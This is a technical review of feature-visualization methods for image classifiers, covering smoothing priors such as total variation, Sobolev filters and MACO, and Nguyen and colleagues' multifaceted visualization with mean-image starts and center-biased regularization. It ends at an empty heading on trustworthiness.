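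The earlier worked example shows why shrinking the blur helps. With σ = 1, a fine wave that repeated every 4 pixels could not grow beyond an amplitude of 0.41. Halving σ raises that limit to 2.8, and the wave gets close to it within about a dozen steps, while the coarse wave grows by only about a fifth. The broad layout can therefore form under the wide blur, and a short final phase with a narrow blur is enough to add edges. Nguyen and colleagues also believe that the early smoothing leads the search to better local maxima, with more global structure.

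The random shifting, called jitter, comes from Google's 2015 DeepDream work. Nguyen and colleagues kept a canvas of 272 by 272 pixels, larger than the 227 by 227 that the network accepts. At each step they picked one of the 2,116 possible crops at random and updated only that part of the canvas.

Jitter counteracts the checkerboard that strided convolutions leave in the gradient. In the earlier example, a pixel lies under four, two or one positions of the filter. Averaged over the unshifted image and shifts of one pixel across, down or both ways, every pixel lies under (4 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.25 positions, so the checkerboard cancels out over many steps. Jitter also keeps the optimization from favoring patterns that excite the unit only at one exact alignment.

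Mahendran and Vedaldi express the same idea as maximizing the image's expected activation under a random shift, which they estimate with one new shift per step. They allow shifts of up to about a quarter of the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in that layer. For AlexNet's class scores, the stride is 32 pixels, so the image moves by at most 7. In their "tree frog" example, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

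Unlike a blur, jitter does not weaken edges, but Nguyen and colleagues still saw unnatural colours and repeated fragments of objects when they used it. They saw no clear improvement when they added jitter to total variation, which suggests that the two have partly the same effect.

### Total variation

The total variation of an image u is

TV(u) = ∫ ‖∇u‖ dx,

the sum of its slopes. Unlike the squared-slope penalty of a Gaussian blur, it makes a sharp edge no more expensive than a gradual ramp. Noise remains expensive because brightness goes up and down at every pixel, whereas an edge changes it only once. The penalty therefore favours flat patches with sharp borders.

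Those flat patches cause a numerical problem. The derivative of the penalty is

−div(∇u / ‖∇u‖),

where div is the divergence, which measures how much a field of arrows spreads out from each point. The formula divides by the slope, so it has no value where the slope is zero, and the penalty drives much of the picture towards exactly that. The function |t| has the same difficulty in one dimension. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so gradient descent with a fixed step keeps jumping from one side to the other.

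Baust and colleagues mention two remedies: adding a small constant ε to the denominator, or using a specialized algorithm called a primal-dual scheme. Nguyen and colleagues used another specialized algorithm, split Bregman. After each gradient step on the activation, they ran 100 inner iterations to find an image close to the current one but with low total variation. A separate setting controlled how close it had to stay. They found that this method was more flexible than adding the penalty to the objective and gave slightly better results.

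Mahendran and Vedaldi did add a penalty to the objective. For a picture made of pixels, it is

R(x) = (1/N) Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^{β/2},

where the sum runs over all pixels and colours, and N is a scaling constant. Setting β = 1 gives total variation. In their inversions, this produced isolated spikes. A bright disc of radius r that rises by 1 above its surroundings has a total variation of 2πr, the length of its outline, so the penalty falls as the disc shrinks. A tall, narrow spike can therefore supply the brightness that the network needs at one point for very little cost. Values of β below 1 match the slopes in real photographs better, but Mahendran and Vedaldi note that they make the spikes worse.

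They chose β = 2 as their default, which removed the spikes but made the picture blurrier. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the penalty with β = 2 is the sum of squared slopes and no longer total variation. They also used this default for activation maximization. Later papers often cite their work as the source of total variation in this field, but its activation-maximization images were made with essentially the same penalty that a Gaussian blur applies.

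Writing the penalty into the objective still has an advantage over blurring, because the penalty's weight no longer changes with the step size. Mahendran and Vedaldi also scaled each term to be around 1 for a reasonable image, which let them use nearly the same settings for every network and layer.

Thirteen people who did not know this research compared pairs of AlexNet inversions made with no, weak or strong regularization, and picked the one in each pair whose content was easier to understand. Some regularization was always better than none, and strong regularization was clearly best for the deepest layers. The study varied only the amount of smoothing, so it does not show whether people prefer one kind of smoothing to another.

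### Bilateral filters

A bilateral filter is a Gaussian blur with an extra factor in its weights:

x_p ← (1/W) Σ_q exp(−|p − q|² / 2σ_s²) · exp(−|x_p − x_q|² / 2σ_r²) · x_q.

Here p is the pixel being updated, q runs over its neighbours, and W makes the weights add up to one. The first exponential is the ordinary blur, which gives less weight to distant pixels. The second gives less weight to pixels of a different colour.

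Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ_r is 0.1. A neighbour that differs by 0.05, perhaps because of faint noise, keeps 88% of its usual weight. A neighbour across an edge where brightness jumps by 0.6 keeps almost none. The filter therefore averages out the noise on each side of the edge without mixing the two sides.

*Class visualization with bilateral filters* shows Tyka's results for GoogLeNet classes such as tarantula, pelican and chain, but does not compare them with results from Gaussian blur. *Feature Visualization* describes the bilateral filter as a slight improvement. The filter distinguishes edges from noise only by their contrast, so strong noise survives if σ_r is too small, and weak edges disappear if it is too large. Baust and colleagues consider the need to tune σ_r a drawback.

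Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, ran into this kind of problem with brain scans. They compared total variation with a switching bilateral filter, which replaces only the pixels it classifies as noisy. Total variation smoothed the images subtly, mostly in high-contrast areas. The bilateral filter smoothed them too drastically, possibly because the background pixels had low values.

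Unusually, they also knew what some of the networks had to detect, because they had added artificial lesions to the scans. The lesions were either sharp-edged squares or soft-edged circles, and a separate network was trained to find each kind. The images from the network trained on squares contained sharp rectangles, while those from the network trained on circles had rounder patterns with softer edges. At least in this simple case, the visualizations reproduced a real difference in sharpness.

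### Sobolev filters

Baust and colleagues looked for a filter that would smooth less than a Gaussian but be just as easy to apply. They started from the fact that a gradient depends on how one measures the size of a change to the image. If D is the quantity to minimize and v is a small change to the image, then D changes at the rate

⟨∇D, v⟩ = ∫ ∇D(x) v(x) dx.

This ordinary inner product takes no account of whether v is smooth or noisy. The H¹ inner product, which comes from the theory of Sobolev spaces, adds a term for slopes:

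⟨g, v⟩_H¹ = ∫ g v dx + γ ∫ ∇g · ∇v dx,

where γ sets how much the slopes count. The Sobolev gradient is the image g for which ⟨g, v⟩_H¹ equals ⟨∇D, v⟩ for every v. Integration by parts turns the second integral into −γ ∫ (Δg) v dx, if we ignore the borders of the picture. The two sides can agree for every v only if g − γΔg = ∇D, which gives

g = (Id − γΔ)⁻¹ ∇D,

where Id is the operation that leaves an image unchanged. Convolving ∇D with a fixed filter S_γ gives the same result, so the update is

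u ← u − τ S_γ * ∇D.

This is update blurring with a different filter. We can compare the two filters by again splitting the picture into waves. The Laplacian Δ multiplies a wave that repeats every P pixels by −4π²/P², so the Sobolev filter multiplies it by 1/(1 + 4π²γ/P²). The Gaussian multiplies it by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). Choosing γ = σ²/2 makes the filters match on broad shapes, and the table shows how they differ on finer ones.

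| Period of the wave (pixels) | Fraction left by Gaussian, σ = 1 | Fraction left by Sobolev, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

A Gaussian blur multiplies each spatial frequency by a factor that falls exponentially as the frequency rises, while the Sobolev filter's factor falls only as a power of the frequency. Baust and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of derivatives. A Gaussian blur makes any image infinitely differentiable, while an image in the space H¹ only needs weak first derivatives.

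A researcher can also apply the Sobolev filter to the whole image after each step. The earlier analysis of image blurring showed that the search then settles at a maximum of the activation minus a penalty of (1/h − 1)v²/(2τ) for each wave, where v is now the wave's amplitude and h is the fraction that the filter leaves. For the Sobolev filter, 1/h − 1 is 4π²γ/P², so the penalties for all the waves add up to exactly the squared-slope penalty at every scale, which is again Mahendran and Vedaldi's β = 2 penalty. Applying this penalty as a filter also keeps the search stable, as with a Gaussian.

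Baust and colleagues also combined the two uses in what they call a fluid-elastic scheme, which filters the update, adds it to the image and then filters the image:

u ← S_γ * (u − τ S_γ * ∇D).

For the "king crab" class of VGG19, every version with a Sobolev filter gave sharper images than the corresponding version with a Gaussian filter. Some of the extra sharpness may come from weaker smoothing overall, because Baust and colleagues adjusted both filters to fill the same 11-by-11 grid, and a rough calculation suggests that this gives the Sobolev filter about half the variance of the Gaussian. For the "daisy" class, they also tried total variation on three networks, and the resulting images contained a narrower range of scales than those made by filtering the image.

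Their inversion test, in which one network classifies 1,000 photographs reconstructed from another, also included total variation. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions for which the classifying network's first choice was correct and, in brackets, the percentage for which the correct class was among its top five.

| Method | VGG19 reconstructions, classified by DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 reconstructions, classified by VGG19 |
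|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% (65.7%) | 5.9% (14.4%) |
| Sobolev filter on the update (fluid) | 43.5% (67.3%) | 4.5% (10.4%) |
| Sobolev filter on update and image (fluid-elastic) | 13.8% (30.6%) | 10.4% (21.6%) |

On VGG19, total variation and the fluid scheme are practically tied. They differ by 0.5 points, or five images out of 1,000, and the order reverses for the top five choices. This supports the claim by Baust and colleagues that a simple convolution can replace total variation without its numerical difficulties. On DenseNet121, total variation did slightly better than the fluid scheme, though both did badly.

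The test is weak evidence about which filter is best for activation maximization. Inversion tries to match a full list of activations from a real photograph, which constrains the picture in thousands of ways. Activation maximization constrains only one unit, so the prior has far more influence on the result.

### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* describes the image by its Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and position of each wave in it, and optimizes those. If z is the list of coefficients, the image is

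x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and ⊙ multiplies each coefficient by its own weight in w. Olah and colleagues choose the weights so that all frequencies have equal energy once one divides a typical photograph by them. In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly proportional to its period, so broad waves get large weights.

The weights act twice in ordinary gradient ascent. By the chain rule, the gradient for a coefficient is its weight times the strength of the matching wave in the pixel gradient, and the weight applies again when the new coefficient becomes part of the image. For the same strength in the pixel gradient, a wave therefore grows in proportion to the square of its weight. If the weight is proportional to the period, a wave that repeats every 4 pixels grows 64 times more slowly than one that repeats every 32. With a Gaussian blur of σ = 1 on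 the update instead, it grows only 3.4 times more slowly.

Olah and colleagues use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient so that every coefficient moves by a similar amount. With Adam, the weight acts only once, and the finer wave grows about 8 times more slowly. But Adam also largely cancels the excess of fine detail in the raw gradient, because the size of each step no longer depends much on the size of the gradient. The image therefore tends to build up a mix of broad and fine waves similar to a photograph's. *Feature Visualization* shows that taking steps of equal size for every pixel instead increases the high frequencies.

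Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used the Cholesky decomposition to switch to three uncorrelated colour coordinates.

This fixes the main fault of blurring, which is that it keeps removing fine detail from the image. An edge can now form if the gradient supports it for long enough, but so can noise. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new coordinates change the final image or only how fast the search reaches it. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search had not finished.

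They therefore combined the coordinates with random transformations, which extend the idea of jitter. At each of 2,560 steps, they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels before computing the gradient. A pattern remains in the image only if it excites the unit despite these changes.

### MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this recipe breaks down on newer networks. They used it to make ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem. The weights only slow the growth of high-frequency waves, and Fel and colleagues suggest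 that in very deep networks these waves eventually appear in the image anyway.

Their method, MACO, removes the possibility altogether. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which is its position. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = arg max_φ E_T[ a(T(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ],

where a is the activation of the unit and T is a random transformation. This halves the number of values to optimize and leaves no penalty weight to tune. Phases also matter more to human viewers, because people recognize objects mainly by how waves line up to form edges. For T, Fel and colleagues used only added noise and random crops that covered a quarter of the image on average.

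Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with optimizing pixels directly, using ten kinds of transformation for each. The first measure in the table below is the distance, inside the network, between a synthetic image and real images of its class. The second, FID, is the distance between the whole set of synthetic images and real photographs. Lower is better for both. The last column is the average accuracy of six other classifiers on the synthetic images, which was reported only for the Fourier method and MACO.

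| Network | Distance from real images (pixels / Fourier / MACO) | FID (pixels / Fourier / MACO) | Accuracy of other classifiers (Fourier / MACO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1866 / 1815 / 1473 | 247 / 250 / 231 | 40% / 81% |
| ViT | 1920 / 1817 / 1097 | 269 / 258 / 242 | 40% / 64% |
| ResNetV2 | 1933 / 1837 / 1248 | 346 / 318 / 313 | 38% / 91% |

MACO did best on every measure, though its lead on FID was small. The first two measures favour it somewhat, because they compare the images with ImageNet photographs and MACO takes its magnitudes from ImageNet. The results with other classifiers are more impressive, since an image that depends on the quirks of one network should not transfer well to others.

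The fixed magnitudes do not explain all of this advantage. When Fel and colleagues removed the random transformations from both methods on FlexiViT, MACO's distance from real images was only 4% lower than the Fourier method's (707 against 736), and its FID was slightly worse (325 against 313). This makes sense because the constraint limits how much fine detail an image contains but not how the network arranges it. A picture with natural magnitudes and random phases still looks like cloudy noise. The transformations also reduced the class score that MACO's images reached, from 11.7 without cropping and noise to about 5 with both.

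Fel and colleagues also tested 174 people. Each person saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that would activate a class unit more. People who had seen MACO images of the unit chose correctly significantly more often than people who had seen images from the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no synthetic images. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and the transformer was the hardest to predict.

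Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a unit responds to something rare in photographs, such as very fine stripes covering the whole picture, an accurate image of it would need an unnatural spectrum, which MACO cannot produce.

### What researchers use now

Hand-designed priors remain common, and several are usually combined. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes the limited adoption of feature visualization to this reliance on tricks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the Fourier recipe from 2017, in an existing implementation with its default rotation, scaling and cropping. It visualizes concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". The images showed that one of two ways of computing these vectors picked up more of the background, such as the water around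 boats.

*VITAL* (2025) relies mainly on real photographs instead. It matches the features of the synthetic image to the distribution of features in 50 reference images. Some of its experiments also keep a total variation penalty, with a weight of only 0.00001.

Many recent papers no longer visualize single neurons. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any image. The hope is that each feature will stand for one thing. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, maximized such features with the objective

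φ_l(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂ TV(x),

where φ_l is the activation of feature l and TV is true total variation, with β = 1. Before each step he padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 8, scaled and rotated it at random, and cropped it to 224 by 224. For one feature of a ResNet-18, circular shapes emerged from the noise and then took on the texture of golf balls.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualize the six neurons or autoencoder features that contributed most to a prediction. They checked whether the classifier gave the synthetic image the same label as the original photograph. For a ResNet-50, it did so 92% of the time with neurons and 83% with autoencoder features. For a vision transformer, the figures were 11% and 99%. The prior was the same in both cases, so at least for transformers,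 what to maximize can matter more than how to regularize the image.

It can also change how much regularization the image needs. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied activation maximization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture. They tried total variation, random transformations, a 1/frequency weighting of the gradient, and a Gaussian blur of the gradient that fades during the search. After adjusting the settings by eye, they kept the blur and total variation for single channels but turned both off for autoencoder features, which were extremely sensitive to smoothing. The frequency weighting helped or made no difference in nearly every comparison, so they used it for both channels and features. None of these priors was enough when the search started from noise. They got readable images only by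 starting from a picture the generator had made while they boosted the chosen channel or feature.

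## How can optimization show the different kinds of image that excite one neuron?

Blurring, total variation and frequency weights all make an optimized image look more natural, but each search still produces only one image, which is a problem when a unit responds to several kinds of picture. The "grocery store" class in ImageNet, for instance, includes photographs of produce shelves and of shop fronts, and the class unit has to respond to both. A search can therefore raise its score by placing fruit in one part of the image and pieces of a shop front in another, which produces an image that resembles neither kind of photograph.

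In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues call each kind of image that excites a neuron a facet of that neuron. Repeating the optimization from new random noise rarely separates the facets. Different random starts often end in similar images, as Erhan and colleagues saw in small networks in 2009 and Nguyen and colleagues noted in a 2019 survey.

There is some evidence that variety within a class causes incoherent images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a prior based on a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. Some class units produced a whole object, such as a single table lamp, while others produced fragments, such as patches of fur for a breed of dog. In five classes with poor images, only 2% to 18% of the training photographs showed the object in a standard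 view, compared with 19% to 49% in five classes with good images.

They then moved the standard views from the five poor classes into five new classes and trained a new network on all 1,005 classes. The units for the new classes produced an entire school bus and a terrier standing on its feet. The units for the remaining photographs produced images much like the old ones. However, 2% of a class is only about 26 photographs, which they expanded to about 1,300 with altered copies. A network can nearly memorize so few pictures, which would also produce a tidy image.

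### Selecting pathways through the network

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) made the first attempt to separate facets. They worked with AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 neurons each, and the third, fc8, contains the 1,000 class scores.

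A rectifier works like a switch that is on when its input is positive, and the gradient flows back through it only when it is on. The gradient of a class score is therefore a product of weights and switches:

∂S_c/∂x = w_c M₇ W₇ M₆ W₆ M₅ ∂Φ/∂x.

Here Φ is the output of the last convolutional layer, W₆ and W₇ are the weights of fc6 and fc7, and w_c is the row of fc8 weights for class c. Each M is a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off.

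In an ordinary search, the current image determines the masks. Wei and colleagues added masks of their own to keep chosen neurons off, which leaves what they call a neural pathway. To find the styles of a class, they clustered the fc7 activations of its training images and kept only the neurons that were active in one cluster. The search then maximizes part of the class score,

Σ_{j∈T} w_cj f_j,

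where f_j is the activation of fc7 neuron j and T is the set of neurons left on. For "orange" and "pool table", this gave two visibly different styles of image per class. In other classes, the styles differed in scale, viewing angle or colour.

They chose fc7 because the class scores depend linearly on it. If two photographs both get their highest score for "orange", then any average of their fc7 activations does too. So the class occupies one connected region of fc7, which can be wide enough to contain the activations of very different pictures.

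Masks on other layers separated other kinds of variation. The last convolutional layer has a 6 by 6 grid of positions, and Wei and colleagues switched on only part of it to see what the class unit responds to in each place. The "terrier" unit responded to a dog's head everywhere. The "monastery" unit responded to domes at the top of the picture, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

They also imitated dropout, a training technique that switches off a random half of the neurons in fc6 and fc7 at each step. Switching off different halves produced different poses, species and layouts. The choice of neurons seems to affect the style more than the random starting image does, although they showed only two such choices, with two starting images each.

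In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues credited Wei and colleagues with the first method of this kind, but objected that it showed only two facets per output unit and offered no systematic way to find the rest. That is slightly unfair, since Wei and colleagues distinguished three styles of Angora cat in an image-editing demonstration. A more basic limitation is that masking changes the network. An image that maximizes the score through half of the neurons may not strongly excite the intact unit, because the other half may subtract from the score.

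The published descriptions of the method also differ. Wei, Zhou and colleagues write on *mNeuron*, the web page for their software, that they selected the most active neurons in each cluster and maximized those neurons' total activation. This search does not target the class unit.

Wei and colleagues also tried to correct the unnatural colours of earlier images. A network's response depends only weakly on the overall colour balance. They demonstrated this with six differently coloured versions of one picture whose activations in the last convolutional layer differed by less than 1%. The class score therefore gives the search little reason to choose realistic colours. Their remedy adds the penalty

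Σ_p ‖x̃_p − d̃_p‖²,

where x̃_p is a small patch of the image and d̃_p is the most similar patch in a database of real photographs. The tildes mean that they first rescaled both to the same average brightness and contrast. The search alternates between finding the best matches and changing the image.

In an inversion test on 100 photographs, this reduced the relative pixel error from 0.51 to 0.32. Part of the gain came from the starting image, since starting the older method from an image built from the same database reduced the error to 0.45. Activation maximization had no original image for comparison, and Nguyen and colleagues still saw repeated fragments and missing detail in the results.

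### Starting the search from a mean image

Nguyen and colleagues leave the network intact and change only the image from which the search starts. Their algorithm for a class unit has six steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the fc7 activations of each, a code of 4,096 numbers.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the codes vary most.
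3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to put points with similar codes close together.
4. Divide the map into k = 10 clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization from each of these mean images, with total variation and jitter as priors.

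All ten searches have the same objective, but they can end in different images because gradient ascent reaches only a local maximum. A mean image of red peppers is probably closer to a maximum that looks like red peppers than to one that looks like green peppers.

Averaging 15 photographs nearly erases their individual outlines, because each contributes only a fifteenth of its contrast, but colours and layouts that most of them share remain strong. Nguyen and colleagues also tried 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs and judged 15 to work best. They do not explain why the larger numbers did worse, but dividing 1,300 photographs into ten clusters leaves an average of 130 in each, so a cluster would usually have too few for a mean of 200.

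The method works with any large collection of natural images, not just the original training photographs, as long as some of the images excite the unit.

### Can a t-SNE map reveal how many facets there are?

Because k-means runs on the t-SNE map, the facets depend on how accurately the map represents the codes. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a map can have clearly separated clusters even when the original data are barely clustered.

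The reason lies in how t-SNE measures similarity. Let d_ij be the distance between the codes of photographs i and j. The algorithm first computes

p_j|i = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

which is large if j is among the nearest neighbours of i. It chooses each σ_i so that every photograph has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the map so that a similar formula, applied to distances on the map, gives nearly the same values.

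Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. The values of p therefore stay the same, and so do the maps that t-SNE can produce.

For example, two clusters might have squared distances of 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances about 31.6 and 31.8, a difference of only 0.4%, yet the map looks the same. Bergam and colleagues applied a version of this construction to real measurements from 2,638 cells, and the map of the altered data was hard to tell from the original.

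The construction keeps the order of the distances, so each photograph's nearest neighbours stay the same. Bergam and colleagues also cite earlier theorems guaranteeing that t-SNE separates clusters that are compact and far apart in the original data. Photographs in the middle of a cluster are therefore likely to resemble one another in fc7, and step 5 requires only that. A gap on the map is much weaker evidence that a class has distinct facets, because t-SNE could equally have produced it by pulling apart a continuous range of pictures.

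Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often puts extreme outliers into a cluster, so an unusual photograph may not get a facet of its own. Clustering the 50-number codes directly would avoid both problems, but Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison with that method.

### The facets of class units

The algorithm produced different images for the same class unit. For "grocery store", they resembled rows of different kinds of produce, a scene with a cashier, or the front of the shop. For "movie theater", some showed rows of seats and a stage, and others showed the building from outside by day or by night. The images for "bow tie" included a tie on a white background and ties worn by one or two people or by cats.

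The facets differed less in some classes. Three of the ten for "bell pepper" showed green peppers, on the plant, on a cutting board or against a dark background. For "fishing reel", several showed a reel against white, dark, blue or green backgrounds, but others showed a reel next to a fish or people fishing at sea.

The network did not always assign these images to the intended class. For two of the "grocery store" images, it ranked "custard apple" and "fig" first and "grocery store" second. Maximizing a class score can also raise the scores of similar classes, as with the hartebeest and the impala. The result also fits the training data, where some photographs in the "grocery store" class show little except apples or artichokes.

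Nguyen and colleagues judged the images to be better as well as more varied. The backgrounds had distinct colours, so a viewer could recognize an underwater scene or a clear sky, whereas earlier methods produced much the same background for every class. The objects also appeared less often as repeated fragments.

### Facets of hidden units

A hidden unit has no class of photographs to start from, so Nguyen and colleagues ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network and kept the 1,000 that excited the unit most. For a unit that sees only part of the image, they used the corresponding patches. They then clustered these images by their activations in the unit's own layer. In a convolutional layer, these are the activations of all channels at one position, which amount to 384 numbers in the third layer. Keeping only the top 25 to 150 images did not noticeably improve the results.

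Units in the first two layers had no visibly different facets. We should expect this in the first layer, because a unit there computes a weighted sum of the pixels in its patch. Among patches with the same norm, only the one with the same pattern as the weights gives the largest sum.

From the third layer on, the facets became more varied. At first they differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and near the output in the whole scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant view of two ostriches. Nguyen and colleagues connect this with invariance, the tendency of later layers to respond in the same way despite larger changes in the image. In their introduction, they describe units at all levels as multifaceted, but their results for the first two layers do not support this.

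The units in fc6 and fc7 were harder to interpret. One image for an fc6 unit looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 validation images that excited the unit most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater". However, the wider set of 1,000 images included bells, human faces and trucks.

For this unit, the starting image made almost no difference. Even when the search started from a mean image of human faces or vehicles, it produced something like a turtle with goggles. Another unit produced a yellow dog whether the search started from a white photocopier or a truck. A few fc7 units also each converged to one image from every start, but to a more coherent one, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

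Nguyen and colleagues consider several explanations. The clusters may be impure, in which case a larger k might separate the turtles from the divers. The unit may respond to two or more apparently unrelated concepts, a property researchers now call polysemanticity. It may be one small part of a pattern spread over many neurons and mean little by itself. Or the photographs may share a simple feature that is easy to overlook.

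To decide between these possibilities, Nguyen and colleagues applied two methods that trace a unit's activation back to the pixels of a photograph. Deconvolution gave pictures too noisy to use. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. The unit may therefore respond to a rounded outline that vaguely resembles goggles, though they considered the question unresolved.

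They also tried to stop the searches from converging by adding an L2 penalty on the distance between the image's code in a late layer and the code of its mean image. Preliminary tests showed no improvement.

Using validation images caused a different problem for class units. The "ostrich" unit's clusters included leopards, lizards and other birds, largely because the validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so at least 950 of any 1,000 selected images must come from other classes. Searches that started from a mean image of these animals often produced ostriches instead. In the convolutional layers, however, the final image usually resembled the photographs in its cluster.

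The generator paper by Nguyen and colleagues partly checks the multifaceted results for hidden units. Its images often suggested the same feature as the multifaceted ones, although the searches did not start from mean images. The main exception was faces, which the generator rendered badly. The check is not fully independent, because the generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from the fc6 activations of a network with the same design.

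### Why does a mean image help?

Nguyen and colleagues propose two explanations. A mean image may give the search a rough layout of colours, such as green below and blue above, which the search then fills with suitable detail. Alternatively, the mean may still contain faint copies of the 15 photographs, and the search may recover one or more of them.

To investigate, they chose pairs of photographs from different clusters of the same class and blended them:

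x₀ = (1 − t) x_A + t x_B,

with eight values of t between 0 and 1. They then ran the search from every blend and from the two originals. If the search filled in whatever layout it received, a half-and-half blend might give a hybrid. If it recovered one of the photographs, the result should share that photograph's details.

In the "ostrich" example, one photograph showed large heads against a blue sky and the other showed distant birds on a grassy plain. Each search produced one facet or the other, not a mix, but the details did not match either photograph. Even a search that started from an unaltered photograph changed the subject and produced a different number of ostriches.

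The starting image therefore seems to determine the colours and the general kind of scene, while the search determines the objects in it. Results from the 15-photograph means support this. The search often did not follow the faint outlines that remained. For example, it produced a cheeseburger and a milk can smaller than the ones in the mean. Nguyen and colleagues lean towards the layout explanation but do not regard these observations as conclusive.

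Two other pairs show that the starting image only partly controls the result. One pair, for "fishing reel", combined a fisherman against water and sky with a fish on grass. The two starting images nearest the fisherman, including the photograph itself, produced a close-up of a reel, which was in neither picture. The fisherman appeared only from the third starting image on. At the fish end, the search added more fish instead of reels.

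The second pair was a stuffed pepper and one that had been cut open, and every search seemed to produce a whole pepper. Perhaps the network never learned to associate the stuffing with the class, or whole peppers may be so common in training that a wider range of starting images leads to them. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that stuffed and whole peppers may share too many features, such as shiny skin, for the starting image to pull the search towards one of them.

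When the search does not produce a facet, the cause is ambiguous. For example, one of the ten "bell pepper" clusters contained stuffed peppers, but the search did not reproduce the stuffing. Either the unit gives the stuffing little weight, which would be a finding about the network, or the search moved from that facet to an easier one.

### Center-biased regularization

Separating the facets does not fully prevent repetition. A "beacon" photograph usually shows one lighthouse, while optimized images tend to show several, or pieces of several. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which at each step both strengthens existing objects and starts new ones, with no simple way to keep only the first effect.

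In early experiments, very strong smoothing tended to produce a single blurry object in the centre. Total variation probably explains the single object, because it grows with the length of a shape's outline, and n equal discs have √n times the total outline of one disc with the same total area. Four small lighthouses therefore incur about twice the penalty of one large lighthouse that covers the same number of pixels.

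Center-biased regularization, the second method in the 2016 paper, draws this blurry object first and then sharpens it, with little chance for new copies to form. It has five phases. Each step uses the same split Bregman smoothing as the paper's other experiments, with a weight λ that keeps the smoothed image close to the unsmoothed one, so a larger λ gives a sharper image. The table shows how the settings change over the first three phases, which last 150 steps each.

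| Phase | Canvas (pixels) | Closeness weight λ | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 × 227 | 0.001 | 11 |
| 2 | 272 × 272 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 3 | 327 × 327 | 2 | 1 |

Phases 2 and 3 begin by enlarging the image by 20%. Each step works on a random crop of 227 by 227 pixels, as with ordinary jitter, but the centre of the crop must lie within a small square in the middle of the canvas. If the crop's centre is never more than 5 pixels from the canvas's centre in any direction, a border about 45 pixels wide gets no gradient in phase 3, so no new objects can start there.

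The last two phases sharpen the object using only the central 127 by 127 pixels of the gradient, about 31% of its area. Phase 4 applies these pixels to the centre of the image for 30 steps. Phase 5 applies them anywhere in the image for 10 steps, so that the edges do not look much blurrier than the centre.

The images had far fewer repeated fragments, although the method does not guarantee a single object. It also biases images toward a central object, whether or not the unit responds best to one. That suits ImageNet, where most photographs have their subject in the middle, but it would work less well for a unit that responds to rows of produce.

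Nguyen and colleagues also combined center-biased regularization with mean-image starts. With center-biased regularization alone, the "milk can" unit produced a single can with no surroundings. When optimization also started from a mean image with a blurry brown area, that area became a table with the can standing on it, and the colours improved. But adding the center bias to mean-image starts made no substantial difference, perhaps because the mean image already contains a central object.

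### How far can the results be trusted?

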